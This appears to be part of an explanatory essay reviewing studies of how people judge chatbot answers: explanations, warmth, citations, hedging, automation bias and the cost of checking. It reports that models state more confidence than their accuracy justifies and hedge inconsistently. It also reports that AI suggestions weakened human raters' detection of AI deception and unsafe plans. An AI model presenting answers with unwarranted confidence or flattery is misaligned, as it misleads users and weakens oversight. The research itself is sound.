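In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well people can judge a language model's answers from its explanations. Each of the 301 participants read answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so they had to rely mainly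 on the explanations.

The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which users don't normally see. For a multiple-choice question, they used the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. For a trivia question, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

They found two gaps. To calculate the calibration gap, the researchers measured how far people's confidence was from the model's actual accuracy, then subtracted the same distance for the model's own confidence. To measure each distance, they grouped answers by confidence, compared each group's average confidence with its share of right answers, and averaged the differences, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose someone is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 60% are right, and 50% confident in another 40, of which 50% are right.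 The differences are 30 points and zero, so the distance is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18 points.

The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability with AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

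| Model | Questions | Answers right | AUC, people | AUC, model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 55% | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM2 | Multiple choice | 50% | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o | Trivia | 63% | 0.592 | 0.781 |

Participants overestimated all three models, and their average error in the experiments with GPT-3.5 was about 29 points. They were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' own probabilities helped indicate which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of that information to participants.

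The overestimate may be smaller in everyday use. The researchers chose questions that covered the full range of model confidence, which is why the models got so many wrong. Participants who expected a chatbot to do as well as it usually does would have seemed overconfident on these questions.

Poor discrimination, or being unable to tell which answers are doubtful, is a bigger problem for deciding what to check than overestimating every answer equally. A user who overestimates every answer by 20 points will check too little, but can still start with the most doubtful one. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were not significantly better at judging the answers.

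### Longer explanations and matched wording

Of the 301 participants, 179 read explanations that varied in confidence and length. The model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer, then gave a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words and its short ones 34, while a statement with no explanation was about nine words.

Participants trusted an answer more when the model wrote that it was sure. They trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement. Yet the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

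The effect of length is better evidence for this view than the effect of confident wording. A chatbot's statement that it is sure is relevant information, so a reader who believes it isn't just responding to style. An extra 80 words of explanation that don't help the reader judge the answer are closer to pure style, although a reader could reasonably expect a longer explanation to contain more evidence.

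Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its confidence. They kept only the cases in which a participant happened to see "not sure" wording when the model's confidence was low, "somewhat sure" when it was middling, and "sure" when it was high. Both gaps narrowed in these cases. No participant used a chatbot that consistently matched its wording to its confidence, so the simulation can't show whether people would come to rely on such wording or stop noticing it.

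Matched wording improved participants' judgements of the model but not the accuracy of their own answers, because recognising that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The office worker is better placed because they can check the contract.

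Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may lead models to write more confidently than their own probabilities justify, because people who rate answers tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Another possibility is that once a model has written an answer, it continues with whatever text best fits that answer, usually an argument in its favour. The researchers did not test either explanation.

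### Conversational and warm replies

In a 2026 experiment reported in *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. Some of it was plainly wrong. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) gives the example of a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants who received the more conversational replies found the information more credible.

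The conversational style seems to have raised trust by weakening people's doubts about machines' intuition and judgement (the negative machine heuristic). A conference abstract of *Chat but Verify* instead attributes the effect to social presence, the sense of dealing with someone rather than something. Both explanations could be true. The researchers randomly assigned the style but not participants' beliefs about machines, so the experiment provides better evidence that the style raised trust than of how it did so.

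Liao and Sundar also tested a tool for checking whether evidence supported a reply. Some participants had no tool, some saw only a small warning icon, some could click a button to check, and some had to click it before they could continue. The icon alone made no difference, but participants who clicked the button found the false information less credible. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it, and they may have been more suspicious to begin with, which would make the tool look more effective than it was.

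Because every reply was false, the experiment can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at recognising errors or just more trusting of every answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people a chatbot's answers to six difficult factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. One version of the chatbot was neutral, and the other gave the same answers with emojis, an opening of "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to continue. Participants could look elsewhere before answering.

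The warm chatbot roughly doubled the odds that a participant would accept a wrong answer. Someone who would have accepted half of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about two-thirds of the warm one's. Warmth also appeared to raise agreement with right answers by nearly as much, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. A friendly tone therefore probably made people in this experiment more agreeable in general. It had no significant effect on whether they checked answers elsewhere.

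Participants found both versions warm, rating the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 and the warmer one 5.7. Ordinary chatbots may therefore already have much of the effect.

### Displayed citations

Citations also make an answer look well supported. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links relevant to the answer, while others got links picked at random from those found for other people's questions.

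Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the links were random, though they trusted relevant links more than random ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Participants could hover over a link to see where it led, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with links, or about 10%. When they did check random links, they trusted the answer about as much as one with no citations.

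Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 US adults. They showed participants AI-generated search answers on nine topics, including vaccines and inflation, with and without references. References raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, and it made no difference whether they were valid. Ding and colleagues' participants may have noticed bad links more easily because a random link could lead to a page on an unrelated subject.

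An effect of 0.09 points is very small. References also led people to click more and spend more time on the answer, so a citation can prompt a reader to look further. How credible a source looks may matter more than whether the answer cites one. *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied several features of search answers and found that people were less likely to verify information from highly credible sources. This would be sensible if chatbots reported those sources faithfully, but Seo and colleagues found that they often don't.

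### Hedged wording and marked uncertainty

People respond when a chatbot expresses doubt, but the wording matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* cites an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers. The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." had less effect.

Marking the doubtful parts of an answer has had mixed results, although it would seem more helpful than a general warning because it could show people what to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a model that was wrong on half of them. People who saw the model's least certain words shaded in red agreed with it more than people who saw no sign of uncertainty, perhaps because the unshaded text looked safe by comparison.

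Another group saw an uncertainty score for each step of the model's reasoning. They became less confident in their own answers but also checked less outside the tool, as if the scores replaced that checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, though the questions may have been too hard for any of them to help.

Li and Aral tested coloured highlighting that showed which parts of an AI answer were more or less certain. The highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points, even when it marked some passages as highly certain. Trusting the whole answer less does not necessarily help a user find the error in it.

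### Whether chatbots express doubt where they are weak

Hedges could help readers decide what to check only if chatbots used them where errors are most likely. Research so far suggests they don't do so reliably. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work by Ulmer and colleagues (2025), who found that models favour helpful and decisive answers and hedge little. Eikema and colleagues (2025) found that models chose hedging words inconsistently. When Sree Harsha Tanneru and colleagues (2023) asked models how confident they were in their explanations, their stated confidence averaged 94% and barely depended on the explanation's quality.

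Models may also explain uncertainty less often when it matters most. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* describes a study by Jackson and colleagues (2025) in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A frightened patient would then get less information about the odds than a calm one.

Some current models hold back more, as Claude Opus 4.8 did when it declined many of the requests in Topaz and colleagues' test. Declining is a clear signal, but it doesn't help a user judge the references the model does give. Most research on hedging predates the latest models, and there is too little evidence to say how well the confidence of their wording matches their accuracy on everyday tasks.

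Some kinds of answer also leave less room to express doubt than others. In the memo, the advice about the sceptical colleague will probably contain words such as "may" and "likely", because people usually write about each other's reactions that way. A reference consists of names, a title and a year, and a total is a number, so neither has an obvious place for a hedge. A worker who used hedges to decide what to check would therefore check the advice and skip the references, even if the references were wrong more often. This is an inference from how people normally write, and researchers would need to test it on real answers.

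A worker who judged the chatbot as they would a colleague would also check the advice and skip the references. Researchers who only see which parts of such a memo people check can't tell whether those people are responding to the wording or to their beliefs about AI.

### Good writing as a sign of competence

Fluent wording may mislead users by changing what they believe about the chatbot. People infer competence from good writing, including writing by other people. Steyvers and colleagues cite research showing that longer arguments can seem more persuasive, and longer peer reviews more informative, even when they contain no more information. A user who reads a polished reply may conclude that the chatbot knows the subject. If so, there is much less reason to think that wording matters more than beliefs.

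This would be a form of human projection. A person who explains contract law clearly and in detail has usually studied it, but a language model can write clearly about subjects it often gets wrong. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which several participants considered a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense".

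Yazan and colleagues' results also suggest that beliefs matter. Participants rated how difficult they thought each question was for the chatbot, and this rating was a much better predictor of whether they accepted its answer than the chatbot's tone was. When the answer was wrong, each standard deviation increase in rated difficulty was associated with about 85% lower odds of acceptance. However, participants gave the rating after they had answered. Someone who had just caught an error would naturally conclude that the question was hard for the chatbot, so rejecting the answer could have caused the belief rather than the other way around.

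Li and Aral's experiment gives some support to this view, because telling people that AI had produced a text hardly changed how much they trusted it. People saw identical information labelled as either AI-generated or a traditional search result. The AI label lowered trust by only 0.04 points, and this difference was no longer significant in a further statistical test. But the label referred to AI in general, and people may still have formed beliefs about a particular answer's author from how it was written.

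Researchers could separate the two explanations by choosing the style of each answer at random, so that it is no guide to competence, and telling only half the readers that it was random. They would plant errors in a set of answers, write a polished and a plain version of each with the same facts and length, and give each reader one version. If readers miss more errors in polished answers because they treat good writing as evidence of competence, the difference should mostly disappear among those who know the style was random. If they miss more because polished text simply feels more accurate, the difference should be about the same in both groups.

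Readers might understand the coin toss and still fail to allow for it, so the researchers would need a second measure. Before showing the next answer, they could ask readers how likely the same chatbot was to correctly answer a question on a different subject. Believing that the chatbot is competent could raise this estimate, but feeling that one text is accurate should not. If the researchers also recorded what readers looked up, they could tell whether polished writing stops people from examining an error or makes them accept one they have examined.

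## The view that people check less once an answer is in front of them

An office worker has to open a supplier's contract to summarise it themselves, but if they already have a chatbot's summary they may not open it, even if they know that chatbots make mistakes in summaries. On this view, users miss errors because having an answer removes their main reason to look at the evidence. Their beliefs about AI and the quality of the writing matter less.

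The idea comes from research on pilots and control-room operators, who worked with automated warnings and recommendations long before chatbots existed.

### Omission and commission errors

By the 1990s, airliners had computers that calculated fuel-efficient routes, navigated and diagnosed faults. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied how pilots used these computers. They described two kinds of error that result from automation bias. In an omission error, the computer fails to point out a problem and the person doesn't notice it. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong instruction from the computer without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

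Both can happen with the memo. A worker who accepts an invented report makes a commission error. If the summary leaves out that the contract renews automatically in March, a worker who never finds out makes an omission error. An omission is hard to catch by reading the summary because there is no wrong sentence to check.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment with the same design. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. This happened 100 times over eight flights of about eight minutes each.

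Half the students also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
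| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid improved the students' overall performance, with about 11 more correct responses when it worked and about six fewer when it failed. But more than half of their remaining errors came on the 12 events where it failed. If those events had been the dangerous ones, the higher total of correct responses would have been misleading.

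The students made these errors even though they did not think the aid was perfect. On average, they estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. By their estimate, they should have expected to find about one event in five without help, yet they missed about two in five of the events that the aid did not announce.

The students' beliefs may still have made some difference. Those who made more errors were more likely to say that the aid improved their accuracy and let them offload responsibility. The table in Skitka's report indicates that students who considered the aid less reliable made fewer errors, but the text reports the opposite, so that relationship is unclear.

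In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Pairs made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone, although the second person also had sums to do. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no difference either. When the researchers explained both kinds of error beforehand, students followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions out of six, compared with 3.84 after the usual training. This did not reduce omission errors, perhaps because a missing instruction gives people nothing to doubt.

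### How attention moves away

Complacency is an older term for monitoring a machine too little because it usually works. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people did two flight tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. They noticed 82% of the system's failures when its reliability alternated between high and low, but only 33% when it stayed constant. People who only had to watch the system noticed nearly all its failures.

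In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that both depend on how people divide their attention. A person with several tasks can't watch everything, so they pay less attention to a task that a machine usually handles well. Usually nothing goes wrong, which encourages them to watch it even less. When the machine does fail, they may not look at the evidence, or may look without taking it in.

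This explains how the students could know the aid was unreliable and still miss events. The joystick task needed constant attention, and the aid's announcements gave them a convenient signal for when to look at the gauges. They could have kept relying on that signal without deciding that it was good enough.

Beliefs still matter in Parasuraman and Manzey's account, because a person's attitude to automation and experience of a particular system both affect how much attention they give it. The researchers also concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and that practice alone does not prevent either.

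### From cockpits to chatbots

Some of these conditions also apply to chatbots. A chatbot is often right, its users have other work to do, and they usually see its answer before they have looked at the evidence. For example, a worker with ten minutes until a meeting has good reason to spend them thinking about what to say instead of checking the chatbot's answer against the contract.

But checking a chatbot is usually harder. The students could check the aid by glancing at gauges on the same screen, and they knew the gauges were right. To check a reference, the worker has to search for the report and read it, and may decide that isn't worth the time. Students who skipped a check saved much less time.

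Each of the older aids also did one narrow job, so a student could describe the flight aid's reliability with a single estimate. The flight experiments therefore can't show whether people who have a chatbot's answer check every part less, or only the parts they trust.

Chatbot users also monitor differently from operators, who may watch a system for hours and have seconds to react when it fails. A chatbot user reads a finished text and can go back to it, so fatigue from long periods of watching is probably less important. Automation bias therefore needs to be studied separately in chatbot users.

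### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied whether AI advice makes people answer questions they would otherwise leave blank. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Several newer models got most of the questions right, but the experiments tested how people respond to bad advice, not how often AI gives it.

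In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could ask the AI declined 6%. The AI sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. In the second experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments also tested the effect of money. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the percentage of questions that participants declined or answered correctly.

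| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, participants rate their confidence | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, payment rule shown with each question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
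| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When the AI's answer appeared automatically and nobody was paid for accuracy, the share of wrong answers rose from 38% to 92%. About 34 percentage points of that increase came from questions people would otherwise have declined to answer, and about 20 came from questions they would otherwise have got right.

Participants with AI were also more confident. When participants weren't paid for accuracy, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it. When they were paid, the averages were 74 and 38.

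Payment made people with AI more careful. They asked for advice less often and gave more right answers. In the two experiments that displayed the payment rule with every question, they also declined to answer more often, though still far less often than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected payment to affect declining less when AI was available, but found no evidence of this.

The researchers argue that this can't be sensible reliance on a good tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had no easy way to know that. If AI had usually been right when they used it before, they could reasonably have expected it to be right about films too. Without payment, they lost nothing by answering wrongly. With payment, answering was worthwhile if they thought they had more than a 50% chance of being right, and people with AI were 74% confident on average. Choosing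 to answer was therefore usually reasonable given their confidence, but that confidence was too high.

The results could therefore arise because having an answer stops people from examining their own doubts, or because people believe that AI knows about films. Marcoccia and colleagues say they can't tell whether the effect came from trust, the ease of giving an available answer, or the answer's fluency. They also didn't record whether participants looked anything up, so the experiments measure what people accepted but not how much they checked.

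### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny in place of one's own judgement. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a specific task but keeps thinking about the problem, as when someone uses a calculator.

Their three experiments used questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which bring to mind an obvious but wrong answer. In the original test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some questions and the obvious wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

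In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven questions each. People without AI got 46% right, while those with AI got 71% right when it was told to answer correctly and 32% when it was told to answer wrongly. People with AI consulted it on just over half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They also rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for people without AI.

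The 80% figure probably overstates how often the chatbot changed people's minds. Its wrong answers were the ones that come to mind most easily, so some participants would have given them anyway. Across all the questions with a wrong AI answer, accuracy fell by about 14 percentage points, and people consulted the chatbot on 53% of those questions. If it affected only the answers of people who consulted it, about 27 in every 100 consultations turned a right answer into a wrong one. This rough estimate is closer to a measure of the harm than the 80% figure is.

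Time pressure alone also does not explain why participants followed the AI. In the second experiment, some had 30 seconds per question and others had as long as they liked, but both groups followed about three-quarters of the wrong answers they received. The time limit did reduce accuracy, with or without AI.

In the third experiment, some participants earned money for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. Payment and feedback made them better at spotting the chatbot's wrong answers. They rejected 42% of these, compared with 20% in the group that had neither. They also did better on a question where they could not consult the chatbot, answering correctly 64% of the time, compared with 42% in the other group. Both groups did worse when the chatbot was available but wrong, at 46% and 31% respectively.

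The participants received payment and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which one helped. Payment gives people a reason to think harder. Feedback can also change their beliefs, since someone who has just learned that the chatbot was wrong has reason to doubt its next answer.

"Surrender" is also an interpretation, because Shaw and Nave recorded people's answers but not their thinking. Someone who worked on a problem for a minute, got stuck and accepted a plausible explanation would look the same in the results as someone who never tried. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that Shaw and Nave did not test whether the chatbot's human-like features caused the behaviour, so the results don't show that people were treating it as a person.

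### How an average can hide missed errors

An AI that is often right can make people more accurate overall while they correct fewer of its errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found signs of this in a study of people who check AI systems for mistakes and harmful behaviour. The 416 raters made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. Their tasks included answering factual and reasoning questions, looking for deception by AI models and judging whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe.

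In one form of assistance, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet suggested up to three answers, each with a short reason. Raters saw them in random order and without the model's confidence. For each item, the researchers took the most common answer among three raters. They compared assisted and unassisted raters' answers on the items Sonnet had got right when answering alone and on those it had got wrong.

| Items | Share of all items | Right without assistance | Right with assistance |
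|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet wrong | 34.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Sonnet right | 65.3% | about 76% | about 84% |
| All | 100% | 62.5% | 61.7% |

The approximate figures follow from the others and the 7.3-point gain that Shi and colleagues report on items Sonnet got right. Multiplying each change by its share of the items gives the overall change:

(0.347 × −16.1) + (0.653 × 7.3) ≈ −0.8 percentage points

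The assistance made little difference to the overall score because a large loss on about a third of the items almost cancelled out a smaller gain on the rest. But the raters corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors when they had assistance.

The average was even more misleading for another form of assistance, in which Google's Gemini divided each task into smaller questions and suggested answers to those it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on items that Gemini got wrong when answering alone fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. In one set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers to the smaller questions, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

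These losses matter most when people are checking for rare but serious mistakes. On detailed plans that were unsafe, unassisted raters were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for raters with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% for those with Gemini's. Both assisted groups did better on safe plans, however.

Showing several answers did not solve the problem. When the suggestion Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another was right, raters who chose one of the suggestions picked the right one only 11% of the time in a test of detecting lies and 16% in a test of emotional understanding. They didn't know which suggestion Sonnet ranked first, so they can't have been following its ranking. That suggestion may have come with the most convincing reason, or the wrong answers Sonnet ranks highly may also seem plausible to people.

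Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so they don't show that the assistance caused the changes. The researchers also sorted items by how a model did alone, not by the advice each rater received. In two of the factual tests, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting raters. Worse advice could therefore partly explain why accuracy in one of those tests was 26.3 points lower with Sonnet's suggestions than without them.

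The raters' errors also don't show that they put in less effort. In this study, spending much longer on a task did not consistently make people more accurate. Some raters may have read the suggestions carefully and still found the wrong ones persuasive.

### Missing errors where trust is low

If having an answer in front of them makes people check less regardless of what they believe about AI, they should miss errors as often on tasks where they distrust it as on tasks where they trust it. If their beliefs determine what they check, they should miss fewer errors on tasks where they distrust it. A worker who trusts chatbots to write summaries but not to advise on office politics should then catch a larger share of the errors in the advice than in the summaries, provided both are equally easy to recognise.

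Studies that test this directly are hard to find. Researchers would have to ask people how much they trust AI with each kind of task, then give them answers with equally noticeable errors. Marcoccia and colleagues used only questions about films. Shi and colleagues covered many kinds of task but compared raters' accuracy on each one, not their trust in AI.

Skitka's flight experiment comes closest to showing that people miss errors despite their doubts, since the students underestimated the aid and still relied on it too much. But they expected it to catch four events out of five, so they did not strongly distrust it. *Assistant or Actor?* suggests something similar, since participants' stated need for verification did not clearly vary with their trust, but the study was small and did not measure missed errors.

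Shaw and Nave's results are evidence that beliefs do matter. In their first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. An increase of one standard deviation in trust multiplied the odds by about 3.5, so someone who followed half of the wrong answers would, with that much more trust, follow about 78%. The researchers measured trust in AI in general, after the test. Accepting the chatbot's answers may therefore have led people to report more trust, though in this experiment nobody had told them whether the answers were right.

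People who trusted AI less also opened the chatbot less often. In the second and third experiments, those who used it at most once did about as well as people without it. Distrust may therefore protect people partly by keeping them from seeing an answer. This protection disappears when a search engine or writing tool displays an AI answer automatically. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, automatic answers reduced "I don't know" responses about as much as answers on request, but most participants had requested the AI's answer to nearly every question.

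The claim that beliefs make no difference is therefore hard to defend. A weaker claim is that people check less once they have an answer, even if they have doubts about AI. This fits the flight experiment and remains plausible for chatbots.

The memo's invented error rates illustrate this weaker claim. A worker with accurate beliefs would plan to check the references and the summary, leaving 0.06 expected errors. If the worker made each planned check only half the time because a finished answer was already there, that would rise to 0.185. A worker with the wrong beliefs, who would plan to check the totals and the advice, would leave 0.28 if they also made each check half the time. Accurate beliefs would still help, but they would prevent only half as many errors as they would if the worker made every planned check.

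## The view that checking little is often reasonable

On this view, users know they can't check everything, so they skip the checks that seem least worth the effort and accept that some errors will get through. A worker who spends an hour checking a one-page memo, for example, may lose more time than its errors would have wasted. A missed error can therefore result from a reasonable choice, whereas the earlier views all treat it as a sign that something went wrong in the user's thinking.

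People's descriptions of their own checking roughly match the checking rule. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 US adults in May 2025 who used AI at least once a month. About 95% said they verified some answers but not all, and 39% said they double-checked when the subject was important or high-stakes. Participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) were more likely to verify an answer when a mistake would matter more, when they knew too little to judge it, or when it seemed illogical. Invented references seldom look illogical, however, so the last of these reasons would seldom prompt someone to check one.

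Checking a chatbot also takes work because many answers contain no links. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 chatbot replies and the users' next messages. About 32% of the replies they examined for sources attributed information to a source, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Searching online can also mislead people. Yazan and colleagues cite experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024) in which searching made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true.

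But time may not be the main obstacle. When Warren and colleagues asked whether fact-checking AI takes too long, the average answer was close to the middle of the scale.

### What a check is worth as AI improves

As AI makes fewer errors, each check is less likely to find one. In Lijo's worked example, where finding an error takes five minutes on average, the best time to spend checking is:

minutes of checking = 5 × ln(chance of error / 0.85%)

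Below 0.85%, the best time is zero. The table applies the formula to four error rates.

| Chance that the draft has an error | Minutes worth spending | Chance that an error remains |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% |

A worker who checks as much as is worthwhile leaves errors in the finished work at the same rate whether the AI gets one draft in five wrong or one in a hundred. The better AI saves time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until the worker stops checking altogether. Workers can therefore check sensibly and still regularly miss a few errors.

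The 0.85% threshold assumes that a missed error wastes 600 minutes. If it wastes only 20, and fixing a caught error still takes ten minutes, checking is worthwhile only if the draft is more likely than not to be wrong. Many uses of chatbots are probably like this, since a poor recipe or a clumsy birthday message does little harm.

The argument is weaker for references in an important report, because measured error rates are often far above 0.85%. Users also rarely know when an AI has become reliable enough to trust. In Lijo's example, a worker would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate was below the threshold.

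### Mazes and money

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people rely less on an AI's wrong answers when checking is easier or matters more. In five experiments, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and in most of the experiments it was right 80% of the time.

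When participants saw only the AI's suggestion, they accepted more wrong answers in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the AI's proposed route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, because participants could see where a wrong route went through a wall. Highlighting made no clear difference in the smaller mazes. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to follow and helped no more than the suggestion alone. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion.

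These results show that people catch more errors when a check is easy, but not necessarily that they decide to check more often, because a blue line also makes an error easier to recognise. The experiment with money gives clearer evidence that people choose how much to check, because the mazes and the AI's help stayed the same. Its 114 participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

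Tests with chatbots partly support this view. Marcoccia and colleagues found that paying people for accuracy made them more careful with AI advice. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants rarely asked ChatGPT for sources until they saw examples of how to do so. There were only 11 cases in which participants answered correctly despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT, and they had checked sources in seven of them. But in four of the 30 cases where participants checked sources, they still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer.

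Making a check easier to start does not always get people to check. Yazan and colleagues put a web search button beside every chatbot answer, and some participants still never felt the need to question the chatbot. They stood to gain only about 10 pence a question, so many may have decided that a search wasn't worth it.

### Accepting advice from a less accurate AI

It can be reasonable to accept an AI's answer even when doing the task yourself would be more accurate. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this as a rule for a person who wants the best result after allowing for effort. That person accepts the AI's answer when:

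AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − effort / (gain if right + loss if wrong)

Suppose the office worker would take 20 minutes to summarise the contract and would get it right 95% of the time. If having a correct summary instead of a wrong one is worth 200 minutes of their time, they should accept the AI's summary when it has at least a 0.95 − 20/200 = 85% chance of being right. The worker can then end up with more wrong summaries than if they had written their own, even if they judged the AI's accuracy correctly.

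Holstein and colleagues tested whether bonuses affect how often people accept an AI's suggestions. They gave 180 people five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted images, with an AI's suggestions and confidence ratings. Some participants earned a bonus for every image they identified correctly themselves, and others earned it only on images where the AI was unsure. Without a bonus, participants accepted the AI's suggestion outright for 51% of images. This fell to 13% with the bonus on every image and 20% with the targeted bonus.

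Overall accuracy barely changed. It was 64% without a bonus, 63% with the general bonus and 65% with the targeted one. The targeted bonus helped most on images that people usually identified better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 50% to 57%. Participants with the targeted bonus also completed fewer images and reported more mental effort. Working more independently therefore does not always improve results, although identifying an image from scratch is different from checking a chatbot's answer.

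### Predicting an algorithm and predicting its errors

Users may also check little because they have no good way to tell which parts of an AI's output are likely to be wrong. Popowski and colleagues found that people can predict what an algorithm will do only if it is available (the concept behind it comes easily to mind), compact (the concept forms one coherent idea) and aligned (it applies the concept as the person would).

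Participants predicted which of two posts an algorithm would rank higher. They were right 85% of the time when the algorithm met all three conditions and 54% when it failed at least one, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Even a simple algorithm could be hard to work out. Ranking posts by their share of commas, for example, is compact and aligned, but few people think of it. When participants couldn't find the real rule, they often settled on a familiar one. Among those whose algorithm ignored likes, views and other signs of engagement, 44% thought it used them.

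A chatbot's errors are hard to predict because they don't fit a single coherent concept and because users seldom see what makes an error likely, such as whether the chatbot ran code or how often a fact appeared in its training data. People's sense of which questions are hard also doesn't match which ones the AI gets wrong. A narrower rule, such as "without web search, it invents references to recent papers", may work better because a user can learn and apply it.

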